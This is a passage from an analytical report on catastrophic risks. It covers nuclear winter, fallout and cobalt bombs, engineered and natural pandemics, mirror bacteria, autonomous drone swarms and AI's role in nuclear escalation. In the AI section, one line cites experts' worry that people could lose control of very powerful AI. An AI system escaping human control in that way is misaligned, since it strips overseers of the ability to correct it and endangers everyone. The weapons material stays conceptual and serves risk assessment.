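A US suburb may be a poor guide to the centre of a large South Asian city. In Toon's method, the fuel in an area rises with its population, so a dense city might produce far more smoke than the suburb did. But crowded concrete buildings might collapse and burn poorly. Fire experiments and better maps of what cities contain would help settle this, but rerunning the same climate models would not.

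The Australian wildfires of 2020 provide a partial real-world test of nuclear war simulations. They put about 1 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere, and satellites detected isolated bubbles of it as high as 35 kilometres, so large fires can send smoke into the stratosphere and sunlight can lift it further. However, most of the plume stayed below about 22 kilometres, and the smoke warmed the air around it by less than 4°C. In many nuclear war simulations, smoke heats parts of the upper stratosphere by tens of degrees because it is modelled as pure black carbon. Black carbon made up only about 2.5% of the Australian smoke. Smoke from burning cities could be darker, because it would come from oil, plastics and other materials as well as wood, but nobody has measured it.

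Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found nuclear winter to be a severe danger, while those at the laboratories that design US weapons have tended to stress the uncertainties. This split goes back to the 1980s, when the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that nuclear winter would make even a successful first strike suicidal. The physicist Edward Teller called him a "propagandizer", though Teller mainly argued that the climate effects were too uncertain to predict.

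Ross thinks the weapons laboratories have an interest in playing down the danger, and he criticises them for not working with civilian researchers, but he acknowledges that neither side has been politically neutral. Where scientists work is a reason to check their assumptions carefully, but it isn't evidence of how much soot a city would produce.

### How dark and cold it would become

Early studies described a short, extremely harsh winter. In 1983 Richard Turco, Sagan and colleagues examined wars of 100 to 25,000 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tonnes of TNT). In their central case of 5,000 megatons, about 225 Tg of smoke cooled the interiors of northern continents to about −23°C, and thick smoke persisted for three or four weeks. In their 1985 study, the Academies assumed 6,500 megatons and 180 Tg of smoke, and estimated that temperatures would fall by 10 to 20°C within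 10 to 25 days.

Turco's group assumed that only about 5% of the smoke would start out in the stratosphere. Later models included sunlight heating the soot and lifting it, and simulated winds, oceans and ice in three dimensions. They predict a cold spell that builds more slowly and lasts for years.

For a regional war that puts 5 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere, several such models each give a maximum fall of about 1.4°C in the Earth's average surface temperature. The cooling varies widely between places. In one simulation by Michael Mills and colleagues, land between 30 and 60 degrees north cooled by 1.5 to 5°C in summer and 2 to 8°C in winter, while land in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere cooled by 0.5 to 1.5°C.

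For small amounts, each extra teragram of soot lowers the average global temperature by about 0.27°C, according to the National Academies. The 5 Tg case would therefore cool the planet by about 1.4°C, a dangerous shock, while the soot that Reisner's group found above 12 kilometres would cool it by only about 0.06°C, too little for farmers to notice.

Additional smoke causes less cooling once there is already enough to block most of the sunlight. A curve that the committee fitted to published simulations flattens out at a global average cooling of roughly 10°C. University scientists whose research Ross quotes concluded that a war between Russia and the United States with their reduced arsenals could make the world at least as cold as it was 18,000 years ago, in the depths of the last ice age.

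Modern simulations of the worst case assume 150 Tg of soot. The committee never estimated how much soot its scenarios would produce, so that figure is not a forecast for its 2,000-warhead war. Most results for very large amounts of soot come from closely related versions of one climate model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent models would be.

The timing of the cooling depends on how quickly land and sea lose heat. Soil stores about as much heat as one metre of seawater, while the well-mixed upper layer of the ocean is nearly 70 metres deep. Land can therefore respond within a month, but the upper ocean takes around a decade. After a regional war, cooling would begin within one to three months, spread over all northern land after six to nine months, and peak after two to four years.

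How long the damage lasted would depend on how fast the soot fell out of the atmosphere. Researchers usually measure this by the time the soot takes to drop to 37% of its starting amount. For the same 5 Tg injection, that time is two to three years in one model and about eight in another. After a decade, less than 2% of the soot would remain if the time were 2.5 years, compared with 29% if it were eight. Depending on which is right, a farming community could lose a few harvests or a decade of them.

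Smoke in the stratosphere also destroys ozone, the gas that shields the surface from ultraviolet light. Charles Bardeen and colleagues found that 5 Tg of soot could remove about a quarter of the world's ozone, and 150 Tg up to three-quarters, over about 15 years. At first the smoke would absorb much of the extra ultraviolet light. In the 150 Tg case, ultraviolet light at the surface would rise by 10 to 20% about eight years after the war and stay high for around four years. After the darkest years, survivors would therefore face sunlight more harmful to skin and crops.

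These ozone figures all assume that the smoke is pure black carbon. Smoke with less black carbon would heat the upper stratosphere less and so destroy less ozone there. But the Australian smoke, which was mostly other organic material, set off reactions that researchers had not expected and destroyed about 3 to 5% of the ozone over southern mid-latitudes. Nuclear war models may therefore overestimate ozone loss in the upper stratosphere and, because they have generally left this chemistry out, underestimate it lower down.

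### From failed harvests to famine

The average temperature is a poor guide to the danger for crops. The world has warmed by about 1°C since 1980, so a fall of 1.4°C would take the average only slightly below its 1980 level. But the cooling would arrive within a few seasons, too quickly for farmers to change crops or move fields, and would be several times greater in the interiors of northern continents. A single summer frost can also destroy a crop that would have survived a slightly cooler average, and in simulations of a regional war, frost-free seasons are markedly shorter between two and six years after the soot enters the atmosphere.

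Rain would also decline, because a colder surface evaporates less water. In one simulation with 5 Tg of soot, rainfall dropped by about a tenth worldwide. Ross mentions a study in which a war between India and Pakistan reduced rice growing in China for a decade. Food from the sea would also be at risk, because the light that feeds ocean plants could fall by as much as half in the worst scenarios.

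doc.surf's *nuclear winter*, an encyclopaedia article, reports estimates that a full-scale war between Russia and the United States would starve five billion people within two years. A regional war with hundreds of weapons could threaten up to two billion. The article notes that the models behind these figures still have many gaps.

Such a toll also depends on assumptions about how people would respond, and those about trade are among the most important. Suppose two countries each have 100 million people, and after the cooling one still grows enough food for 150 million and the other enough for 50 million. With the same harvests, everyone can eat if the countries trade, but 50 million people starve in the second country if the first bans exports.

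People might also eat grain that now goes to animals, share food more evenly, plant hardier crops, or produce emergency foods that need little sunlight. Ignoring these responses makes estimates of the damage too high, but assuming that farms still have working roads, fuel, fertiliser and spare parts makes them too low. The countries that normally provide these supplies might be among the targets. The National Academies expect damage to spread through trade, finance and communications, and say that nobody has adequately measured how sudden cooling would affect crops, livestock and fisheries.

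The five-billion figure is therefore plausible for a very smoky war with a poor human response, but it is much less certain than the claim that soot in the stratosphere would cool the ground. If it were correct, about three billion of today's eight billion people would remain, which is more than were alive a century ago. That estimate leaves out deaths from the explosions and other causes.

Chances of survival would vary by region. Every detonation in the committee's scenarios is in the Northern Hemisphere, the soot takes about two years to reach its greatest thickness in the far south, and oceans keep nearby land milder. This fits the earlier finding that Australia is resilient to an unusually wide range of disasters. A southern country with surplus food would have a much better chance of feeding its people than one in the middle of Eurasia, although it would still need to replace imported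 fuel and machinery.

Researchers are now trying to narrow these estimates. The committee called for model comparison projects, in which several teams run the same scenario to show where their results differ. Ross describes one such effort, the ANFOSa project at a research institute in Austria, which is modelling hunger after a nuclear war. A United Nations scientific panel expects to report in 2027 on the environmental effects of nuclear war, in the UN's first study of the subject since 1988.

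### Which effects last longest

Most of the physical damage would fade within a human lifetime. The table gives rough durations from the simulations that the National Academies reviewed.

| Effect | Regional war, 5 Tg of soot | Largest simulated case, 150 Tg of soot |
|---|---|---|
| Less sunlight at the surface | About 7 to 10 years | Longer than in a regional war |
| Ozone loss | About a decade | About 15 years |
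| More sea ice | Up to about 15 years | Probably longer |
| Colder surface ocean | At least a decade | Decades |
| Changed deep ocean | At least 25 years | Centuries |

The deep ocean would take longest to recover. Cheryl Harrison and colleagues simulated a very large war and found that the surface ocean took decades to recover and the deep ocean took hundreds of years. Even after smaller wars, the simulated ocean settled into a new state that was not quite the original. Scientists have used only one family of models for this work, and ocean models tuned to the present climate may be inaccurate after such a shock.

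Changes to the deep ocean could affect fisheries and regional weather for many generations. Crops depend mainly on sunlight, rain and air temperature, which recover much sooner, so farming might become possible again centuries before the ocean recovered.

A self-sustaining ice age would be more serious. Snow and ice reflect sunlight, so a colder world grows more ice, which cools it further. The committee mentions this feedback in its summary as a possible route to long-lasting ice-age conditions. But it reports in its climate chapter that simulations with up to 150 Tg of soot show no sign of runaway cooling lasting decades or centuries, and that triggering it might take a stronger or longer-lasting shock.

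The Little Ice Age shows what a longer-lasting shock might look like. Several large volcanic eruptions occurred within about 50 years in the thirteenth century. In a simulation, they increased Arctic ice and weakened the ocean current that carries heat north, which kept the region around the North Atlantic and Arctic about 0.75°C cooler for nearly a century. Medieval societies survived this period without industry. Cooling of that size and length would make recovery harder but would not by itself rule it out.

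Any species that a nuclear war drove to extinction would be lost permanently. The encyclopaedia article reports an estimate that 40 to 50% of animal species would die out after a full-scale war, while the National Academies call the effects on biodiversity highly uncertain and mention local extinctions. According to a 1975 Academy report, summarised in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a large war could do irreversible harm to ecosystems. Farming could still be possible in a world with permanently less wildlife, provided that people kept their main crops and livestock alive.

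There may be other effects that nobody has thought to model. Frankel argues that studies have tended to underestimate the physical consequences of nuclear war, and that a complete assessment will be impossible for the foreseeable future. This is a good reason to distrust any confident upper limit on the damage, but it is not evidence of any specific effect that would last for thousands of years.

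### Fallout and the cobalt bomb

Radioactive fallout is the effect people most often imagine as permanent. A nuclear explosion creates radioactive atoms, and if the fireball touches the ground, it also draws up soil and debris. The heavier particles fall nearby within about a day, while the smallest can travel around the world. A bomb that explodes high enough produces little local fallout. In the committee's large-war scenario, 1,080 of the 2,000 warheads explode at low altitude or on the surface, so many areas downwind of their targets would receive heavy doses of radiation.

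Each radioactive substance has a half-life, the time in which half of its atoms decay. After t years, the share that remains is

(1/2)^(t ÷ half-life)

Fresh fallout contains many substances with short half-lives, so its radiation fades quickly at first. A common rule of thumb is that the radiation falls to a tenth for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. If it was 1,000 units after one hour, it would be about 100 after seven hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks. People who could stay in good shelter for a few weeks would therefore avoid most of the dose.

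Some substances last much longer. Caesium-137 and strontium-90, which can enter food, have half-lives of about 30 years, so roughly a tenth of them would remain after a century. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, but each gram therefore gives off radiation slowly. Contamination can also reach drinking water. Researchers have found tritium, a form of hydrogen with a half-life of 12.3 years, in deep groundwater more than 10,000 years old, which suggests that recent pollution can get into wells that seem protected.

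Long-lived fallout would cause cancers and close some land to farming for generations. Winds and rain would leave much more of it in some places than in others. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are large cities today, although survivors of the bombings suffered lasting harm to their health. But both bombs exploded in the air, so the cities' recovery is weak evidence of what would happen downwind of ground bursts, which produce much more local fallout.

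A state could try to make fallout worse. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American bomb project, warned that a hydrogen bomb could be designed to do this. Ordinary cobalt placed around the bomb would absorb neutrons from the explosion and turn into cobalt-60, which emits penetrating gamma rays and has a half-life of about 5.3 years. No state is known to have deployed such a weapon.

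The choice of cobalt reflects a trade-off, common to all radioactive weapons, between how intense the radiation is and how long it lasts. A substance with a half-life of days is intensely radioactive, but people could wait in shelters until it decayed. If the half-life were thousands of years, nobody could wait that long, but the same number of atoms would give off far less radiation. Cobalt-60 has a half-life between these extremes, so its radiation is still fairly intense and stays dangerous for longer than most people could remain underground.

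Even cobalt-60 would not make land uninhabitable for ever. If it made an area 1,000 times too radioactive to live in, people could return after ten half-lives, or 53 years, when about one-thousandth of the cobalt-60 would be left. If the area began a million times too radioactive, it would take about 105 years. Each further thousandfold increase would require 1,000 times as much cobalt but add only 53 years.

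Such a weapon could therefore make the loss permanent only through its effects on people during those decades. It would have to reach nearly every inhabited place, including distant islands, or leave so few survivors elsewhere that they later died out.

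## Whether a biological weapon could do permanent harm

Infected travellers could carry a contagious pathogen to distant islands that a cobalt bomb might miss. The pathogen would leave buildings, machines and libraries intact. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a compilation of podcast interviews, Rodriguez contrasts such a pandemic with a nuclear war that kills perhaps 90% of people, wrecks infrastructure and disturbs the environment for five to ten years.

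Survivors of a pandemic would therefore have far more to rebuild with. An ordinary disease could do permanent harm only by killing so many people that the rest died out, or by causing an industrial collapse that the survivors could never reverse. An organism that settled in soil, water and wildlife would be a different kind of threat, because the survivors would have to go on living with it.

### Why a pandemic is unlikely to kill everyone

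An epidemic tends to run out of people to infect. Epidemiologists write R for the average number of people whom each victim infects when nobody is immune. As victims die or recover with immunity, the germ finds fewer new hosts. Once the share of people who can still catch it drops below 1/R, each case leads to less than one new case and the epidemic shrinks. In the simplest model, where everyone mixes evenly and nobody changes their behaviour, the share s who never catch the disease is the solution of

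s = e^(−R(1 − s))

If R is 2, about 20% of people escape infection. If R is 3, about 6% do, and if R is 5, 0.7% do. So in a world of eight billion, even a disease that killed everyone it infected would leave roughly 1.6 billion, 480 million or 56 million people alive, respectively.

A real epidemic with the same R would probably spare more people than this, because people don't mix evenly and they avoid one another when a disease is killing people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, list further obstacles. The disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and spread faster than people could detect and treat it. Evolution may also favour milder strains, since a germ that kills its hosts quickly gives them less time to pass it on.

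Remote populations protect the species only if they aren't all exposed to the disease by the same route. If 100 isolated communities each have a 95% chance of infection, and those chances are independent, the chance that all 100 are infected is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the same supply ship visits all of them, that chance could be close to 95%.

ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a natural pandemic is very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction, and he knows of no credible work describing a plausible way it could happen. The disease would have to infect nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it infected. He does think a pandemic could contribute to extinction alongside other disasters.

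### What a deliberate attack could change

Natural selection favours germs that spread, and extreme lethality often hinders spread, but someone designing a weapon might want both. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that no existing disease has the worst levels of contagiousness, lethality, resistance to treatment and global reach all at once, though known diseases show that each is possible separately. They worry that biotechnology could combine them. AI tools might enable more people to try.

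This argument shows only that such a disease is conceivable, not that anyone could make it. Nobody knows how far the traits conflict in a single organism. A designed germ would also keep evolving after release, and strains that let their hosts live longer might again spread best.

An attacker might use several diseases at once, so that people who survived one could still catch another. A disease might also spread for a long time without symptoms. ÓhÉigeartaigh summarises a "stealth" scenario by Gopal and colleagues in which most of humanity is infected before anyone falls ill. People would not change their behaviour to protect themselves, because they would not know there was anything to avoid. The lack of warning would matter less to communities that always have little contact with outsiders. Laboratories might also detect the germ while it was still spreading silently, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie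 recommend developing tests that can pick up an unfamiliar pathogen before anyone has symptoms.

Gopal and colleagues' other scenario, "wildfire", involves one or more diseases that disrupt food, water, power and policing. Most of the danger may come from a shortage of workers. Suppose that a power station has ten specialists and each has an even chance of surviving. If the station needs any five of them to run, it has about a 62% chance of keeping enough. If it needs nine, the chance is about 1%. Survivors could move staff between stations and would need less electricity, but they would have to organise this while people were still falling ill.

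Both scenarios end in the collapse of civilisation, but it is not obvious that the collapse would be permanent. The power stations and their manuals would survive the epidemic, and perhaps so would a few of the people who ran them.

### Past epidemics and animal extinctions

Disease has killed more people than any other kind of disaster. Most of the figures in this table come from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, and the range for the 1918 share comes from ÓhÉigeartaigh.

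| Epidemic | Deaths | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Plague of Justinian, sixth century | About 25 million | Over 10% of the world |
| Black Death, fourteenth century | Tens of millions | Over 25% of Europe |
| Influenza, 1918 | Over 50 million | 1% to 5% of the world |
| Smallpox, twentieth century | Perhaps 500 million | Spread over many decades |

The Black Death is the best-known case of a region losing much of its population within a few years. Europe's population took roughly two centuries to recover, but farming, trade and government continued. Those societies depended much less on specialised labour than ours do, so their survival is weak evidence about whether a modern power grid could keep running after losing a quarter of its staff. Smallpox killed far more people, but slowly enough for births to outnumber deaths.

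Some indigenous nations of North America lost a much larger share of their people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite losses of 86% among the Massachusett, 95% among the Quiripi-Unquachog and 98% among the Western Abenaki. They note that such losses were most likely where several diseases arrived together among people with no immunity. This supports the worry about attacks with more than one agent.

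Losing 98% of the population would leave 160 million people in today's world, but only 200 in a nation of 10,000. A small group can die out after the same proportional loss that humanity as a whole would survive. Whether 200 people could last depends on the minimum viable population.

Animals provide the only examples of disease helping to drive a species extinct. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, most recorded cases are amphibians, and one is a rat from Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean.

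These cases show that disease can cause an extinction, but the victims were far more exposed than people are. The Christmas Island rat lived only on one small island, whereas people are spread across the world and can close ports and develop vaccines. The amphibians suggest a more general lesson, that a germ can go on infecting a species that has become rare if it can survive elsewhere. The fungus that has killed off frog species infects many kinds of amphibian, some of which carry it without dying, and it can survive for a time in water. A germ confined to one of those frog species would have died out as the species became rare.

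### Weapons programmes and their use

Historical reviews cited by Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe 11 countries with offensive biological weapons programmes between 1915 and 1994. The Soviet programme began in 1920 and lasted until 1992. Signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 did not stop the Soviet Union from spending two more decades on the kind of work that people fear most, developing agents that were more harmful than the natural versions and harder to diagnose or treat.

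Attacks have been much less destructive than these programmes might suggest. States used or may have used biological weapons in 18 cases between 1915 and 2000. In the Second World War, Japanese attacks on Chinese towns caused 330 casualties on average, but one started a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five people.

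Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had directly tried to build a weapon that threatened humanity's existence. Such a weapon would be useless for winning a war, since it would kill the attacker's own people too. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie think states might come to want one as a deterrent, much as nuclear powers threaten retaliation that could destroy both sides. A state that built one purely as a threat could still release it by accident.

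The small death tolls of past biological attacks are weak evidence about how bad a future attack could be, because none used a highly contagious agent designed to spread around the world. The tolls are better evidence about attackers' motives. Most governments and terrorists who have used disease as a weapon wanted to harm particular enemies, and the few groups that hoped to kill nearly everyone have lacked the means.

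### Putting a number on the risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe in three ways. The table converts their results to odds per century.

| Method | How they reached the figure | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of experts | Median answer in 2008 for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 | 1 in 50 |
| Laboratory research | 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year × 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
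| Power law for terrorism | One attack a year × share killing over 5 billion × 10% | About 1 in 7,000 |
| Power law for war | One war every two years × share killing over 5 billion × 10% biological × 10% | About 1 in 20,000 |

The survey took place at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, where attendees were probably more worried than most experts. Nobody had tested how good the participants were at forecasting. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say the answers are likely to be highly subjective and unreliable.

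For the second estimate, they began with a consultancy's assessment that accidents in American research on dangerous pathogens had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied the result by four to include the rest of the world. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause an existential catastrophe, a figure they describe as somewhat arbitrary and deliberately low. If it were one in 100, the final estimate would be a hundred times as high, and no data could show which figure is more accurate.

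The third method uses the pattern in the size of past attacks and wars, where small events are common and huge ones rare. In a power law, the share of events that kill at least x people is

share = x^(−a)

For biological and chemical terrorism, an earlier study estimated the exponent *a* at about 0.5. The share of attacks that kill five billion people is then 1 divided by the square root of five billion, or about 1 in 70,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that one in ten of those attacks would lead to extinction, for example because society broke down.

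Small changes in a greatly change an estimate this far beyond the data. If it were 0.6, the estimate would be about nine times lower, and if it were 0.4, about nine times higher. Their example of a large attack is one by Aum Shinrikyo with more than 1,000 casualties, but the cult's worst attack used nerve gas and killed fewer than 20 people. A contagious disease that kills five billion would be a different kind of attack on a far larger scale. The pattern might break down well before that point because of the limits on epidemics, or new technology might make huge attacks more common than they were in the past.

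The one-in-ten step matters most to whether the damage would be permanent, and it is a guess. The estimates also differ in what they cover, since the survey estimate is for extinction, while the one-in-10,000 figure also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude and are useful only for rough comparisons. They argue that this uncertainty should not reassure anyone, because an extremely low estimate, if wrong, is more likely to be too low than too high. They also argue that preventing such catastrophes would be very good value for money, since extinction would mean losing about 10^16 years of human life, assuming ten billion people for another 1.6 million years. Thorstad's point about other dangers applies here too. If all other dangers together carried a one in 10,000 chance of extinction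 each year, humanity could expect only about 10,000 more years, and the loss would be roughly 160 times smaller.

ÓhÉigeartaigh summarises their view of the extinction risk as "extremely low" but not ruled out, and contrasts it with Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 over the coming century. The disagreement is about future technology, and its size shows how little the historical record constrains the answer.

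### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms that might escape most of the limits on ordinary epidemics. Many molecules in living things differ from their mirror images as a left hand differs from a right. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite versions throughout. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once.

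In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create a mirror organism. Some of them had long aimed to create one, and most had at first doubted that mirror life could pose a major risk. They published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the article. They judged that the ability to make mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. Two of them, writing in Think Global Health, later estimated 10 to 30 years.

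The concern about mirror bacteria starts with the immune system, which recognises many invaders by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror-image proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells need and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria constantly slip through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. They would not need to be adapted to people, so they might also infect an unusually wide range of animals and perhaps plants.

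Outside the body, viruses and other microbes limit the growth of wild bacteria. But viruses that infect normal bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could not use many natural nutrients, but some nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think that many natural environments contain enough of these for common bacteria to grow. Mirror bacteria might then spread like an invasive species, carried by the animals they infected and evolving as they spread.

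If all this happened, people could not remove the mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues consider mirror antibiotics, resistant crops and viruses built to attack the bacteria, and conclude that no one could deploy these measures throughout nature. They might protect some people and farms, but they could not stop the bacteria from persisting elsewhere and causing new infections. The group therefore warns of "unprecedented and irreversible harm" even from a mirror bacterium that could infect relatively few species.

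Mirror bacteria would be a very poor weapon for anyone who wanted to survive the attack. The two members of the group find it hard to imagine anyone using them this way, except extremists who wanted to cause as much harm as possible. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of a July 2026 report by the research organisation RAND, adds that some people might wrongly believe they could control the bacteria. An accident could have the same result as an attack. Built-in safeguards might fail, and once anyone had made a version with safeguards, others could make one without them.

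### Reasons for doubt

No mirror bacterium exists, so nobody has observed one infecting an animal or growing in soil. The evidence about immunity comes mainly from individual mirror molecules, and a whole bacterium might trigger other defences or damage tissue in ways the body could detect. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis necessarily uncertain. They say they "cannot rule out" pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, but they do not predict them.

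The argument also depends on whether mirror bacteria would gain more from having few predators than they would lose from having less to eat, which experiments have not yet measured. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* supports the warning but accepts that they would begin at a metabolic disadvantage. If lack of food limited them more than predators limit their rivals, they might persist in a few places and do little harm.

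The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, reported that some researchers thought alarms and calls for a moratorium were premature without proof that mirror life is feasible or dangerous. But nobody could get direct proof of danger until someone had made the organism. Adamala and colleagues also say the potential benefits of mirror cells are small, since laboratories can make useful mirror molecules without them. They want research on those molecules to continue.

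Support for the warning has grown, but most of it does not come from independent tests. RAND's strategists consider the expert assessment reason enough to plan, which is sensible for a risk of irreversible harm but adds no biological evidence. Testing how individual mirror molecules interact with immune systems could provide some evidence, and Adamala and colleagues recommend this research because it would not require building a mirror bacterium.

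### What scientists and governments have done

After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. The two scientists wrote in Think Global Health that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. They announced a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris for June 2025 and further meetings in Manchester and Singapore. They also reported that the US National Academies had begun an independent study.

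The voluntary halt may not be complete or lasting. The summary of RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) mentions laboratories that have said they aim to build a mirror cell. The report argues that prevention is the only reliable defence, because once the organism existed, knowledge of how to reproduce it could spread quickly. RAND recommends that the United States work openly with other scientific powers, especially China, and warns that an effort limited to allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

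Governments have moved more slowly than scientists. On 31 July 2026, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policy responses, but the United States Government (2026) had already issued a policy against high-risk life sciences research, dated 20 July. Wain-Hobson (2026) reports in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that a footnote extends the ban to the creation of mirror organisms, and welcomes it.

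The ban applies to federal funding. Institutions that break the rules can lose that funding and become ineligible for it for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). A privately funded laboratory would be harder to stop. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the US government would need new legislation to manage the risks of private research, and that no government had yet outlawed work on mirror life. It quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-time supporter of tighter controls, who fears that the policy as a whole could be too loose or too strict in practice.

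### Diseases that end and organisms that stay

To do lasting damage, an organism must both remain in the environment and stay dangerous after people have adapted to it. The bacterium that caused the Black Death still lives in wild rodents on several continents and occasionally infects people. It no longer threatens whole societies, partly because antibiotics can treat the infection and people can control the rats and fleas around them.

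An organism that persists could eventually destroy more settlements than a deadlier one that dies out. If an epidemic had a 50% chance of destroying each surviving settlement and then disappeared for good, about half of the settlements would be left 300 years later. If an organism in the soil had only a 1% chance of destroying each settlement in any year but never went away, about 5% (0.99^300) would be left after the same period, unless people learned to protect themselves or founded new settlements faster than they lost old ones.

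People could evolve resistance over many generations, but the organism might face little pressure to become milder. A germ that needs living people to spread may spread less if it kills them too fast. One that can grow in soil and water doesn't have this limit, so it could remain just as deadly however few people were left. The plants and animals that people eat would need resistance too.

Medicine and protected farming might contain the danger, as long as someone could produce mirror antibiotics and resistant seed. After an ordinary pandemic, survivors could go back to simple farming while they relearned how to run factories. If mirror bacteria had spread as widely as Adamala and colleagues fear, survivors might need factory products before they could farm safely.

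## What AI weapons could add and whether the harm could be undone

Autonomous weapons also depend on factories, which limits how long they could keep killing after a collapse. Not every danger from AI has that limit. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry about two broad paths to catastrophe: people turning very powerful AI into a weapon, and people losing control of it. In the second case, the cause of the disaster might still be active while survivors tried to rebuild.

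### How many people autonomous weapons could kill

Armed forces had self-guiding weapons long before modern AI. Torpedoes that home in on sound date from the Second World War, and dozens of countries have ships with guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) cites a 2017 survey that found 49 deployed systems able to engage targets without a human operator.

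More recent cases are harder to verify, because a drone that can attack on its own looks the same whether or not a person is steering it. A 2021 United Nations report suggested that a Turkish-made drone had autonomously attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya. Israel used a swarm of drones to find and strike targets in Gaza in 2021. Drones capable of full autonomy have reportedly flown in Ukraine since 2022, though it is unclear whether anyone has used them that way. In 2026 activists still described such attacks as real but not widespread. Armies are evidently willing to use autonomy in ordinary fighting, but none of these cases involved killing on the scale of a nuclear explosion.

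Autonomy could allow much larger attacks because software can direct as many drones as factories can build, while human pilots take time to train and can fly only a few drones each. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has estimated what a mass attack might cost. He assumed that a small drone carrying an explosive costs $100, that half of the drones succeed, and that delivering them doubles the price. For 100,000 casualties, the cost is

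100,000 ÷ 0.5 × $100 × 2 = $40 million

A Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million, according to Maas and colleagues. A state with nuclear weapons would therefore save little by switching to drones. Drones might appeal more to a government that couldn't obtain uranium or plutonium.

The table applies Aguirre's assumptions to larger attacks and treats every casualty as a death. The last column compares the number of drones with the roughly five million that consumers bought worldwide in 2020.

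| Deaths | Drones needed | Cost | Time to make them at the 2020 consumer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200,000 | $40 million | About two weeks |
| 1 million | 2 million | $400 million | About five months |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | $1.6 trillion | 1,600 years |

An attack that killed a million people looks feasible on these figures, but one that killed half of humanity does not. Even the smaller attack would probably be harder than the table suggests. Half of the drones might succeed against a crowd with no warning, but far fewer would once people stayed indoors and armies began jamming the drones. Small drones also have short ranges, so someone would have to bring them close to every city. However, a government at war could build far more drones, and in 2020 US Navy planners were already discussing swarms of up to a million.

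Maas and colleagues count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people across several regions. They think drone swarms are unlikely to do this in the near future unless political, economic or technical conditions change. Their market figures predate the full-scale war in Ukraine, so they may understate what factories can now produce.

Autonomous weapons could also kill indirectly. Drones might spread a chemical or biological agent, or attack nuclear power plants and the narrow shipping routes that much of the world's trade depends on. People could carry out many of these attacks without autonomous weapons, and the lasting harm would come from the disease, radiation or shortages that followed.

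A drone swarm would not last long after industry collapsed. If a fleet lost a tenth of its remaining drones each month to crashes, worn-out batteries and broken motors, and no factory replaced them, about 8% would be left after two years and 0.2% after five. The researcher Alexey Turchin, whose work Maas and colleagues review, thinks swarms could contribute to a collapse in a very large war but would be unlikely to become an existential risk.

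AI weapons might do more lasting harm where the factories kept running. Governments have always needed soldiers and police to enforce their orders, and some have fallen when their troops refused to fire on crowds. Autonomous weapons would carry out such orders. Maas and colleagues list mass repression and genocide among the uses of these weapons that need more study. But drones alone would not make a tyranny permanent, because its rulers would still age, quarrel and depend on technicians to maintain the machines.

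### AI in nuclear decisions

AI could make a nuclear war more likely without changing what the bombs do. Maas and colleagues describe six hypothetical ways this could happen.

| Role of AI | How it could lead to nuclear war |
|---|---|
| Authorising launches or choosing targets | The system treats a false alarm as an attack |
| Speeding up a conflict | Leaders have less time to check what is happening |
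| Running systems that nuclear forces rely on, such as power grids | A fault spreads to warning or command systems |
| Producing false information | Leaders wrongly believe that an attack is coming |
| Helping hackers break into command systems | Someone launches a weapon without authority, or a state mistakes the break-in for the start of an attack |
| Tracking submarines and other nuclear forces | One side strikes first, or the other fires early for fear of losing its weapons |

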